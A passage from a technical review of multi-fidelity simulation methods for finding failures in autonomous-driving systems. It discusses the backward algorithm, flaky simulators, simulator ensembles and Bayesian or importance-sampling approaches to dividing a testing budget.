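Koren and colleagues' 2021 method does most of its searching in a low-fidelity simulator, then replays the crashes it finds in a high-fidelity one. Replaying a crash may not reproduce it. The car might brake a few tenths of a second earlier in the high-fidelity simulator and miss the pedestrian. But the replayed run may still come close to a collision, and a small change in its last second could cause one. The method looks for that change with the backward algorithm, which starts training at the end of a run and works towards the beginning.

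### Learning a game from the end

The algorithm comes from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, a player who presses buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps, so a learner has almost nothing to learn from. If a reward requires N correct choices in a row, each between two options, random play needs about 2ᴺ attempts to reach it, or about a million for 20 choices.

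Salimans and Chen recorded one demonstration of the game and started the learner a single jump away from a reward. Once the learner could reach the reward reliably, they started it slightly earlier, halfway up a ladder, then earlier again. At each stage it only had to reach situations it could already handle. For N choices, the number of steps then grows roughly with N² instead of 2ᴺ, so 20 choices take hundreds of steps. They confirmed this growth rate on a toy problem in which any wrong move sends the learner back to its starting point.

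The learner's reward is the game score, so it does not have to copy the demonstration. It scored 74,500 points against the demonstration's 71,500, partly by using a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known about. Because the learner can depart from the demonstration, the algorithm is suitable for adapting crashes from a low-fidelity simulator to a high-fidelity one. A low-fidelity crash is a flawed demonstration, because repeating it exactly in high fidelity may not cause a crash.

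However, Salimans and Chen could not find settings that made the method work for all of Gravitar or Pitfall. They also describe a balance that matters in safety testing. A learner must act randomly enough to keep trying alternatives, or it stops learning, but not so randomly that its mistakes keep it from succeeding from the beginning.

### Adapting a crash

Koren and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

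1. Run adaptive stress testing in the low-fidelity simulator until it finds a crash.
2. Convert that run into a demonstration for the high-fidelity simulator. If one simulator advances by 0.5 seconds and the other by 0.1, for instance, each disturbance has to become five.
3. Start the high-fidelity simulator near the end of the demonstration, and train a neural network to choose the remaining disturbances.
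4. When the network finds a failure, move the starting point back and continue training.
5. Repeat until the starting point reaches the beginning of the run.

Salimans and Chen moved the starting point only when at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score. Koren and colleagues move it after a failure because they are looking for crashes, not training a reliable player, and every extra high-fidelity step takes a lot of computation.

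The algorithm has to restart the simulator from the middle of a run many times. In AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, a tester can either load a saved state or rerun the simulator from the start to that point. Rerunning can take a lot of computation. If a run has 50 steps and training begins five steps before the end, the simulator repeats 45 steps to try five new ones, an average of ten simulated steps for each new one.

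A state loaded from the low-fidelity simulator may lack something the high-fidelity simulator needs, such as a tracker's memory of earlier sensor readings. The high-fidelity simulator might also never reach that state by itself, so a crash that starts from it may not be a real failure. The tester can rely on the crash only if the search has worked back to the beginning of the run, or if the starting state was reached by replaying the disturbances in high fidelity.

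### When to reject a crash

Some low-fidelity crashes are spurious, and the search could spend a long time trying to reproduce them. If the starting point has moved back five times without the network finding a failure, Koren and colleagues reject the crash as spurious and try another from the low-fidelity simulator.

Allowing a few moves is sensible, because very close to the end there may be too little time left to cause a collision. But five moves may not be enough. The published code, AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.backward_algorithm*, moves back one simulation step at a time. With steps of 0.1 seconds, five moves cover half a second, in which a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second travels half a metre. If the high-fidelity car brakes early and stops three metres short, nothing likely to happen in the last half second will cause a crash. A hesitation two seconds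 earlier might have caused one, but the search would stop before trying it. Rejecting a candidate therefore doesn't prove that the high-fidelity simulator has no similar failure.

### Five case studies

In four case studies with their pairs of crosswalk simulators, Koren and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that ran adaptive stress testing directly in the high-fidelity simulator.

The experiments also tested two ways of starting the high-fidelity search. One began with an untrained network, so only the demonstration came from the low-fidelity simulator. The other reused the network that had already learned to cause crashes in the low-fidelity simulator. The table gives the number of steps as a percentage of the baseline's high-fidelity steps.

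| Difference between simulators | Low-fidelity steps | High-fidelity steps, new network | High-fidelity steps, reused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 57% | 44% | 34% |
| Rounded dynamics | 122% | 28% | 6% |
| Missing tracker | 250% | 41% | 6% |
| Lidar perception | 74% | 5% | – |

With a new network, the method needed between 4.7% and 44.1% of the baseline's high-fidelity steps. The lidar result is the most encouraging because replacing a whole perception system resembles the difference between a research simulator and an industrial one much more than rounding numbers does.

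The fifth case study used DriveSim, an industrial simulator. The method found a failure after 4,060 high-fidelity steps, which took 10 hours. Koren and colleagues did not run a baseline, so the result shows that the method can work with such a simulator but not how much time it saves. At the same speed, the 44,800 steps that a direct search needed in the tracker case would have taken about four and a half days.

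A simple driver model still controlled the car in DriveSim. A production driving system can fail in many more ways. For example, its neural networks can misinterpret camera images, and a low-fidelity simulator without images cannot provide demonstrations of those failures. The 10-hour search is therefore stronger evidence about handling a slow simulator than about testing a complicated car.

### Counting the cheap steps

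The savings look different once the low-fidelity steps are included. Let H₀ be the number of high-fidelity steps in the baseline, H₁ the number in the new method, and L the number of low-fidelity steps. If a low-fidelity step costs a fraction c of a high-fidelity step, the new method saves time only if

H₁ + cL < H₀, or c < (H₀ − H₁) / L

In the tracker case with a reused network, the method replaced 44,800 high-fidelity steps with 2,750 high-fidelity steps and 112,000 low-fidelity steps. This cut high-fidelity steps by 94%, but the method takes less compute than searching the high-fidelity simulator directly only if a low-fidelity step takes less than about 38% of the compute of a high-fidelity step. That threshold is (44,800 − 2,750) / 112,000.

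| Difference between simulators | Highest c that saves time, new network | Highest c that saves time, reused network |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Rounded dynamics | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Missing tracker | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Lidar perception | 1.29 | – |

A limit above 1 means that the method would save time even if low-fidelity and high-fidelity steps took equally long. This can happen because finding a low-fidelity crash took fewer steps than the baseline.

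Three of these research simulators probably saved little or no time. Rounding a number does not make it faster to calculate, so a step takes about as long to compute in the rounded simulator as in the precise one. The method would then take 28% longer than the baseline with a reused network and about 50% longer with a new one. The tracker is a simple filter that needs little arithmetic, so removing it is unlikely to cut the computing time per step by the 62% that the method requires. With the longer time step, each update involves much the same work, and the method would take about as long as the baseline with a new network and about 9% less time with a reused one.

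With lidar, however, tracking thousands of particles makes each high-fidelity step slow. The low-fidelity steps take almost no time by comparison, so most of the 95% reduction should translate into saved time.

Koren and colleagues built the simulator pairs to isolate particular differences rather than to demonstrate the largest possible speed-up. The step counts show that crashes found in one simulator can carry over to the other despite each kind of difference. Whether the method saves time depends on the simulators a developer has.

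The time spent on low-fidelity steps is unlikely to matter for DriveSim. Each high-fidelity step takes 8.9 seconds, so even the tracker limit of 0.38 would allow 3.3 seconds for each low-fidelity step, and a simple crosswalk simulator is far faster than that.

The speed gap can be much smaller when both simulators run real driving software. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used two driving systems that also operate on research vehicles. Its low-fidelity tests ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the high-fidelity ones, probably in part because the planning software has to run in both. If each step followed the same ratio, c would be between 0.25 and 0.56, and in the tracker case with a reused network, the method would take from 31% less time than the baseline to 46% more.

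Spurious crashes add further computation. If only one candidate in four transfers and the tester runs a new low-fidelity search for each, finding one that transfers in the tracker case would take 448,000 low-fidelity steps on average. The limit on c would fall from 0.38 to 0.09, even before counting the high-fidelity steps used on the three rejected candidates. The added computation may be less in practice, since one low-fidelity search can produce several crashes.

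### One figure for each method

Koren and colleagues report a single step count for each method in each case and do not report how much it varies between runs. Reinforcement learning starts from random choices, so another run of the same search could find a crash much earlier or later. Salimans and Chen could not measure this variation for their game, because one training run occupied 128 graphics processors for two weeks.

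Sorokin and colleagues ran the same high-fidelity search six times on an emergency-braking scenario, for three hours each, and found between 32 and 150 failures per run. They used an evolutionary search, so the spread may differ for reinforcement learning. But if identical searches can differ by a factor of almost five, a single comparison in which one method needs 41% or 44% as many steps as another is weak evidence. The lidar result, a factor of about 21, is harder to attribute to chance.

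### Why a trained network can be worse than a new one

In the tracker case, reusing the low-fidelity network cut the number of high-fidelity steps from 41% to 6% of the baseline. But the reused network sometimes found no failure.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, had seen a similar problem when they reused a failure search on a new version of the system under test. Continuing to train the old network often gave worse final results than training from scratch. One probable reason is the balance that Salimans and Chen describe. A trained network concentrates on disturbances that caused crashes before, and if these no longer work, it may not try enough others to find ones that do.

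Corso and Kochenderfer address this by keeping the old networks and training a new one alongside them. Another network learns how much weight to give each of them in each situation. In one experiment, a car's blind spot shrank from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions. The old solutions remained useful where the blind spots overlapped, and the new network could learn the rest. Corso and Kochenderfer also added adjustable transformations for systems that fail in different ways, such as cars with blind spots on opposite sides. In their experiments, transfer improved the search's performance and reduced training. But these experiments covered changes to the system under test, and transfer between simulators may be harder.

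A simpler precaution is to train a new network if the reused one finds no failures. The demonstration is still available, so the tester wastes only the high-fidelity steps already run.

### Failures with no cheap counterpart

Koren and colleagues warn that some failures in a high-fidelity simulator have no counterpart in a low-fidelity one. If a car crashes because its lidar confuses a pedestrian with a parked van, a simulator that gives the car the pedestrian's approximate position cannot produce that crash. They argue that this matters less for finding one instructive failure than for finding all failures or estimating how often they happen.

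The reply is reasonable early in development, when the car still has obvious faults and an engineer can start repairs with any realistic crash. The backward algorithm can also find some failures that the low-fidelity simulator does not show, because the algorithm trains in the high-fidelity simulator and can depart from the demonstration. If the tester supplied a low-fidelity near miss with the parked van as a demonstration, the algorithm might even find the lidar mistake.

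The reply gets weaker as the car improves, though. Suppose a car has 100 distinct faults, of which 25 can cause crashes in the low-fidelity simulator. Each round of testing finds one of those 25, and the engineers fix it. After 25 rounds, the low-fidelity search finds nothing, but the car is still unsafe because it has the 75 faults that the developer needed the high-fidelity simulator to reveal.

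When Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in both kinds of simulator, at most about a quarter of those that failed in high fidelity also failed in low fidelity. This overlap probably understates what the backward algorithm could find, because it might recover some of the other failures by changing the disturbances slightly. However, the algorithm still needs a low-fidelity crash to start from.

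The reply is also hard to reconcile with the goal of finding the most likely failure. If the most likely high-fidelity crash comes from a lidar mistake, a search that starts from low-fidelity crashes may return a much rarer one. Further training with the backward algorithm can help only so much, because the algorithm searches among similar runs. Some of its improvement in the Go-Explore study may also have come from extra computation, because Koren and Kochenderfer gave it ten times as many samples per iteration as the original solvers.

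### Sending information back down

Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, criticise the 2021 method for passing information only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one. Their algorithm passes it both ways. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and treats the result as known once it has enough samples. After a run of familiar situations, it switches to the high-fidelity simulator. If it then meets unfamiliar ones, it returns to the low-fidelity simulator to explore. What it learns in high fidelity replaces the corresponding part of its low-fidelity model, so later low-fidelity planning uses that knowledge.

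The test used a grid of 16 squares, where an opponent tried to block or catch the system under test. In the high-fidelity version, either one had only a 20% chance of moving as intended when in a puddle, while the low-fidelity version ignored puddles. Over 25 trials, the two-way method found up to six times as many failures per high-fidelity sample early in the search, but this advantage disappeared once it had learned the grid.

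Two-way learning could partly address the problem of missing failures, because the low-fidelity model can learn about dangers that its designers left out. For example, once the opponent learns in high fidelity that puddles slow the other player down, it can take them into account when planning in low fidelity. But the danger has to occur in the high-fidelity simulator first, and the algorithm must keep a count for every combination of state and action, which is easy with 16 squares. Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their version handles only discrete problems and that its planning method limits the size of the environment. It therefore could not yet search even the crosswalk, where positions, speeds and sensor errors all vary continuously.

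## 2023 to 2026: the same tests run in different simulators

Koren and colleagues replay crashes from a low-fidelity simulator in a high-fidelity one to judge whether they were spurious. This works only if the high-fidelity simulator is accurate. One way to check that without a real car is to run the same scenarios in a second realistic simulator and see whether the same system fails again.

### One pedestrian detector, two commercial simulators

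Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020). They tested PeVi, a system that looks for pedestrians in front of a car and warns the driver but does not brake. They used PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators for the car industry. In every scenario, the car drove along a straight street while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best scenarios so far, chose the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed. In each simulator, forty 150-minute searches produced 400 scenarios.

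All 800 scenarios were dangerous, meaning that the pedestrian came within a metre of the car or within half a second of being hit. A scenario counted as a failure if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. PeVi failed in 57% of the PreScan scenarios and 59% of the Pro-SiVIC ones, so the totals suggest little difference between the simulators. Borg and colleagues then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

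| Simulator that produced the failures | Failures | Failed again in the other | Still dangerous, but PeVi saw the pedestrian | No longer dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |

Only 34% of the PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of the Pro-SiVIC failures recurred in PreScan. PeVi also failed in Pro-SiVIC on 38 (22%) of the 171 scenarios it had handled in PreScan, bringing its total failures there to 116 (29%) of the 400 PreScan scenarios. Learning that PeVi had failed one of these scenarios in PreScan would therefore raise a tester's estimate of how likely it was to fail in Pro-SiVIC only from 29% to 34%.

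Results from the two simulators also suggested different explanations for the failures. The PreScan failures depended mainly on the car's speed, while most of the Pro-SiVIC failures depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern that held in both was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car travelled at 72 kilometres per hour or more. An engineer could rely on that pattern more than on any single failure.

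Some of this disagreement must come from differences in how the simulators model the world. But a single simulator can also give different results when it repeats a scenario, and a scenario can change when someone rebuilds it in another simulator. Testers need to rule out both causes before they attribute a disagreement to the simulators' models.

### When a simulator disagrees with itself

Engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Adaptive stress testing assumes that this cannot happen, as do Go-Explore and the backward algorithm when they replay disturbances to return to an earlier situation.

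In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times in CARLA or BeamNG, two driving simulators. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. The table gives the lowest and highest share of flaky tests across the requirements.

| Simulator and driving software | Tests | Flaky tests |
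|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 23–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so flakiness depends heavily on the scenario as well. Flakiness also affects how many failures a tester finds. In the BeamNG setup with traffic, running each test once revealed 240 lane-keeping failures, while running each test ten times and keeping the worst result revealed 669.

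Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), which describes *SDC-Scissor*, a tool for choosing which driving tests to run, excludes the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky from its dataset. Amini and colleagues argue against this. Two of them watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible run, in which the streets disappeared. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 varied in more ordinary ways, such as the car hitting another vehicle in some runs and missing it in others. Discarding such tests could remove the close calls that a safety tester most wants to examine.

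More recently, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a neural network that drives from camera and laser data. In 96 scenarios (44%), the test was flaky, meaning that the number of safety violations changed between runs. In MetaDrive, a much simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The scenarios and driving software differed, so this is not a direct comparison, but it shows that a more detailed simulator can be much less repeatable than a simple one.

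To find the source of the variation, Osikowicz and colleagues recorded the sensor readings and driving commands at every step and looked for the first difference between two recordings. The variation comes from the simulator if the readings differ first, and from the driving software if the commands do. All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three sets of readings, so most of the variation began as the simulator set up the scene. Small differences can then grow, as in one motorway scenario where a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe collision. In other runs it stayed slightly behind, and the collision was mild enough for the car under test to carry on.

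Fixing the random seed does not prevent the same test from giving different results. Game engines perform many calculations in parallel, and their order can change between runs. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum, which can shift a vehicle slightly. Osikowicz and colleagues cite *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), which traced variation in CARLA to its game engine. The system under test can also be random. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of a lift controller that uses a genetic algorithm and so behaves differently each time, even in a perfectly repeatable simulator.

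Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. But a scenario that fails in one run out of ten on average has a 35% chance of passing all ten repetitions, and getting that chance below 5% takes 29 repetitions. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests would vary between runs, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) between 82% and 96%.

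Flakiness also makes simulators harder to compare. A test that fails half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, even in the same simulator, so running it once in each of two simulators reveals very little. Testers should compare failure rates over many runs.

### When the scenario changes in translation

Borg and colleagues worked hard to build the same scene in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The work required a two-month research visit by a member of the replication team. They removed buildings and shadows to leave less that could differ, but some differences remained. The PreScan pedestrian was a man who swung his arms, and the Pro-SiVIC pedestrian was a woman who pumped hers like a sprinter. In Pro-SiVIC, mountains also hid the horizon and the road had a narrow dirt shoulder. The simulators used different coordinates, so the team had to convert every starting position,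 and a mistake could have changed the scenario without anyone noticing.

Simulators can also differ in how they connect to the system under test. PreScan shared its data with PeVi directly, while Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds. PeVi's software was too slow and missed about one in five, leaving gaps of 80 milliseconds, in which the fastest cars travelled two metres. Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result. They concluded that the lost messages had not affected the outcome, because the messages before and after them held nearly the same data.

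A tester can look for translation errors by removing perception from the test and running a simple controller that is given the car's exact position. If the car follows the same path in both simulators, the road and the vehicle are probably equivalent in the two. If the paths differ, cameras or neural networks cannot be the cause.

Once repeated runs agree and the scenes match, the remaining differences come from the models, and comparing several measurements can help locate them. When Borg and colleagues ran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the pedestrian's closest distance to PeVi's warning area changed by no more than a metre in 87% of them. The shortest time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. Borg and colleagues suspect the sensor models and recommend guiding searches with measures that depend less on those models. This should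 make results more consistent, but it could steer the search away from real failures caused by sensors.

### Digital siblings

If testers cannot rely on any single simulator, they might do better by combining two. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used two general-purpose simulators, which they call "digital siblings", to predict failures in a *digital twin*, a simulator that reproduces one particular vehicle. A digital twin can take up to five years to build, and the smaller companies that test cars for manufacturers often have no access to one.

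The siblings were BeamNG, in which vehicles can deform, and Udacity, in which they are rigid. The twin was a simulator of the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car. The tests covered three neural networks that use camera images to keep a car in its lane. Each network had two versions, one trained on plain simulator images and one on images altered to look like photographs.

The method has five steps:

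1. In each sibling, search for winding roads on which the car leaves its lane.
2. Run the roads from each sibling in the other.
3. Sort the roads into a grid by number of bends and sharpest curve, and calculate the share of failures in each cell for each sibling.
4. Multiply the two shares to get a combined map.
5. To evaluate the prediction, run the same roads in the twin and compare the maps.

In one cell, for example, the car never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity, so the product of the two failure rates was 0. The car did not fail in the twin. In another cell, the car failed on every road in both siblings, so the product was 1, but its failure rate in the twin was 0.5.

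Biagiola and colleagues generated 10,260 roads. The table shows how well each map correlated with the twin's, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Plain | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
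| Epoch | Photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combined map did best in four of the six cases, but its lead was 0.01 or less in two of those, and it did worse than both siblings in the last row. When Biagiola and colleagues used the car's distance from the lane's centre instead of its failures, BeamNG alone correlated better with the twin than the combination did in all six cases. The main benefit of combining the simulators is protection against picking the worse one, since a tester without a twin cannot know which one is worse. Even the highest correlation in the table for photo-like images, 0.521, accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the twin's failure rates.

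The twin is also a simulator, so its results do not record real failures. Biagiola and colleagues justify using it by citing earlier research that found no statistically significant difference between the steering angles of three lane-keeping networks in the twin and in the physical car. But similar steering angles overall do not guarantee that both cars would leave the lane on the same roads. The physical car is a small model, so even a perfect twin would provide little evidence about a full-size car in traffic.

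### Scoring each scenario in several simulators

The digital siblings method runs a separate search in each simulator and compares the results afterwards, so each search may spend hours refining failures that the other simulator will not reproduce. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) instead run every new road in two simulators during the search. Their method, MultiSim, gives each road several scores: how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each simulator, how much those distances differ, and how much the road differs from earlier ones. It favours roads unlike earlier ones on which the car strays far, and by similar distances, in both simulators.

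Sorokin and colleagues used three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car, the last of which had served as the digital twin in 2023. They tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, ViT and TCP. They call a failure "valid" if it occurs in all three simulators. To check this, they reran a sample of the failures from each search five times in every simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if the car failed every time.

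On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid. The paper's introduction gives 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in one simulator, but its summary of results reverses these two figures. The rates varied widely with the pair of simulators and the system tested. BeamNG paired with Donkey gave 99% valid failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. The best pair for TCP was BeamNG and Udacity, with 80%, so a tester would not know in advance which pair to choose.

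This comparison also favors MultiSim because its failures have already occurred in two simulators and only have to recur in the third, while a failure found in a single simulator has to recur in both of the others. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure. For DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as searching in the best pair of simulators. For TCP, searching in BeamNG and Udacity together found significantly more than searching in either alone.

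Every method had the same time limit of six hours, or three and a half for TCP, so using a second simulator means that MultiSim tries fewer roads. For DAVE-2, the BeamNG and Donkey pair took 40% of the time limit on average to find its first valid failure, compared with 22% to 26% for single simulators. For TCP, the BeamNG and Udacity pair took 31%, compared with 59% to 80%. Few of the differences in speed between MultiSim and single simulators were statistically significant.

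Searching in one simulator and checking the failures in others afterwards takes less time than searching in several at once. Sorokin and colleagues spent about 1,395 hours on all their searches and a little over 25 hours checking more than 6,000 failures. When searching in one simulator finds as many valid failures as searching in several, as with DAVE-2, checking them afterwards may be enough.

They also trained a surrogate model to predict from a road's shape whether the simulators would disagree, and skipped roads where the predicted probability of disagreement was above 70%. With BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the average number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP, but barely changed it for ViT. The training data came from ten earlier searches, five of which they ran to find disagreements.

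Setting up the simulators may be the larger burden. BeamNG needed Windows, and Udacity did not run on the same Windows computer, so the experiments required a second machine. TCP, which its developers had trained in CARLA, failed consistently in all three simulators until Sorokin and colleagues retrained it on images from them. Retraining finished driving software would change the system a company wants to test. Sorokin and colleagues note that no existing full driving system works in every simulator, so they could not repeat the experiment with one.

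### What agreement shows

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a real defect in the driving system. Agreement makes a real defect more likely if the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 scenarios would make a real car fail, and that each simulator reproduces 80% of these failures and wrongly reports a failure in 30% of the harmless scenarios. If the simulators' errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

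| Simulators that must all report a failure | Real failures reported | Spurious failures reported | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Two | 12.8 | 7.2 | 64% |
| Three | 10.2 | 2.2 | 83% |

If the second simulator instead repeats every error of the first, the share stays at 40%. Real simulators probably fall in between. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, so a failure in both is weaker evidence than a failure in two unrelated simulators. All three simulators also showed the same kind of asphalt road, on green grass in sunny weather, so a network that loses the lane in heavy rain could pass every test.

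The table also shows that a tester who requires three simulators to agree discards almost half of the real failures. Some of these may appear in only one simulator because the others leave out their cause. Borg and colleagues describe PreScan as stronger on vehicle physics and Pro-SiVIC as stronger on sensors, so the 38 scenarios that PeVi handled in PreScan but failed in Pro-SiVIC could be sensor problems that PreScan does not model. They could equally be faults in Pro-SiVIC. Testers are likely to discard the most real failures when one simulator is much simpler than the other, since most of the high-fidelity failures that Sorokin and colleagues found in SimFusion did not recur in low fidelity.

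Biagiola and colleagues call multiplying the failure rates "conservative" because it avoids false alarms when there is little time for tests on a real vehicle. Using the product to argue that the car is safe would be risky, though, because a cell with a failure rate of 100% in one simulator and zero in the other gets a combined rate of zero. It makes sense to first repair the failures that simulators agree on, but a tester should investigate the others before calling a scenario safe.

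These experiments also matter for choosing between simple and complex simulators, because a complex simulator can misrepresent the causes of failure that a simple one leaves out. PreScan and Pro-SiVIC are both detailed commercial products, yet PeVi's test results differed between them in 213 of the 800 scenarios. Unless the remaining differences between the scenes explain these disagreements, at least one simulator was wrong each time. If Pro-SiVIC had been the high-fidelity simulator in the method of Koren and colleagues, 151 of the 229 PreScan failures would not have recurred on replay, and any that the backward algorithm could not recover would have counted as spurious. Finding out which simulator was right about those failures would require a physical test with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

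## 2024 to 2026: dividing a testing budget between simulators

A developer with a fast simulator and a slower, high-fidelity one must decide how much computing time to give each. The backward algorithm uses a fixed order, first searching for crashes in the fast simulator and then adapting them to the slow one. Simulator ensembles run every scenario in each simulator. Newer methods decide scenario by scenario, using the slow simulator only when the expected benefit justifies the extra time.

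### Predicting a result instead of simulating it

A surrogate model can reduce the number of simulator runs by predicting results from past runs. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, give the example of a satellite model that needs about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of operation, so 500 runs take about a month. Of the 14 papers they reviewed on surrogates in testing, eight used the surrogate to predict how close a scenario would come to failure, instead of simulating it. The other six used it to help decide where to search or which scenarios to keep.

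A common choice of surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. It assumes that similar scenarios have similar results. Suppose that before any tests, every scenario's score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the scores of two scenarios have a correlation of r. If the first scenario scores y, the prediction for the second is ry, with a variance of 1 − r². If the two scenarios are similar and r is 0.9, the variance falls to 0.19, but if they are very different and r is 0.1, it only falls to 0.99.

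Bayesian optimisation uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next test, balancing scenarios that look dangerous against scenarios about which little is known. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) does this by drawing a random function that fits the results so far and simulating the scenario that is most critical according to this function.

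A surrogate is fitted to earlier runs, so it can't be expected to predict a kind of failure unlike any in its training data. A low-fidelity simulator is less limited because its equations of motion also apply to situations that nobody has tested. It still makes errors, but a Gaussian process can learn them.

### Information per unit of cost

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, model the two simulators together. If ρ is the robustness of a scenario e (its distance from failure), they assume

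ρ_high(e) = η · ρ_low(e) + gap(e)

The constant η measures how closely the high-fidelity results follow the low-fidelity ones, and a separate Gaussian process, the gap, models the remaining difference. For every possible test in either simulator, the algorithm calculates how much the result should reduce uncertainty about where the worst scenario lies. It divides that reduction by the amount of the testing budget the run would use and picks the test with the highest ratio. *Safety Validation of Learning-Based Autonomous Systems* (Baheri, 2023) describes a longer research programme on what fidelity contributes to safety validation and robot learning.

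The first results were modest. Shahrooei and colleagues tried the method on three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft. It used between 10% and 24% fewer high-fidelity runs than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. If each of those runs was replaced by one low-fidelity run taking a fifth as long, as they assumed a low-fidelity run would, the method saved between 8% and 19% of the total simulation time. That saving is hypothetical, because their low-fidelity simulators were no faster than the high-fidelity ones. They were copies with noise added or numbers rounded to two decimal places. On the landing problem, ordinary Bayesian optimisation found more severe violations on average.

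Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, applied the same principle to failure rates. They point out that nearly all earlier work on vehicles ignored the computing time of the faster model, which is wrong if the two models are, say, the same simulator with a long and a short time step. Their algorithm chooses the scenario and model that should most reduce uncertainty about the accident rate per unit of computing time. In their test, another vehicle cut in front of the car, and the faster model used the same driving formula with a longer time step. Using both models at least halved the computation needed to reach a similar accuracy. But the scenario had only two variables, the distance between the vehicles and how fast it was changing, and a Gaussian process can cover a two-dimensional space with few tests.

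### A cheap model that only aims

Importance sampling offers a safer role for an inaccurate simulator. The cheap model decides which disturbances to try, the expensive model decides which runs fail, and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. In *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Cheng and Doostan (2025) draw disturbances from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(−ℓ tanh h(x))

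where h(x) is the cheap model's safety margin, negative if it predicts a failure. The function tanh squeezes the margin into the range from −1 to 1, and ℓ sets how strongly the sampling favours predicted failures. Every disturbance that can occur keeps some probability, so mistakes in the cheap model make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

For example, suppose that each model reports a failure in 1% of ordinary runs, and that the margins are large enough for tanh to be close to 1 or −1. Plain sampling needs 9,900 high-fidelity runs to measure the failure rate to within 10%. If the two models agree on every failure, sampling with ℓ = 2 needs about 180. If the low-fidelity model misses half of the high-fidelity failures, even the best choice of ℓ needs about 5,900 runs. If it misses three quarters, the best choice needs 8,200, only 17% fewer than plain sampling.

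Cheng and Doostan tested their method on engineering problems such as a loaded beam and heat flow, with failure probabilities between about 1% and 5%. It typically needed around a million evaluations of the fast model, and they did not count the computing time these took. Ignoring that time is reasonable for a beam formula, but not for a driving simulator that runs only four times as fast as the one it replaces. Like neural bridge sampling, the method also needs slopes, in this case those of the fast model's safety margin.

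### Choosing from an archive of recorded drives

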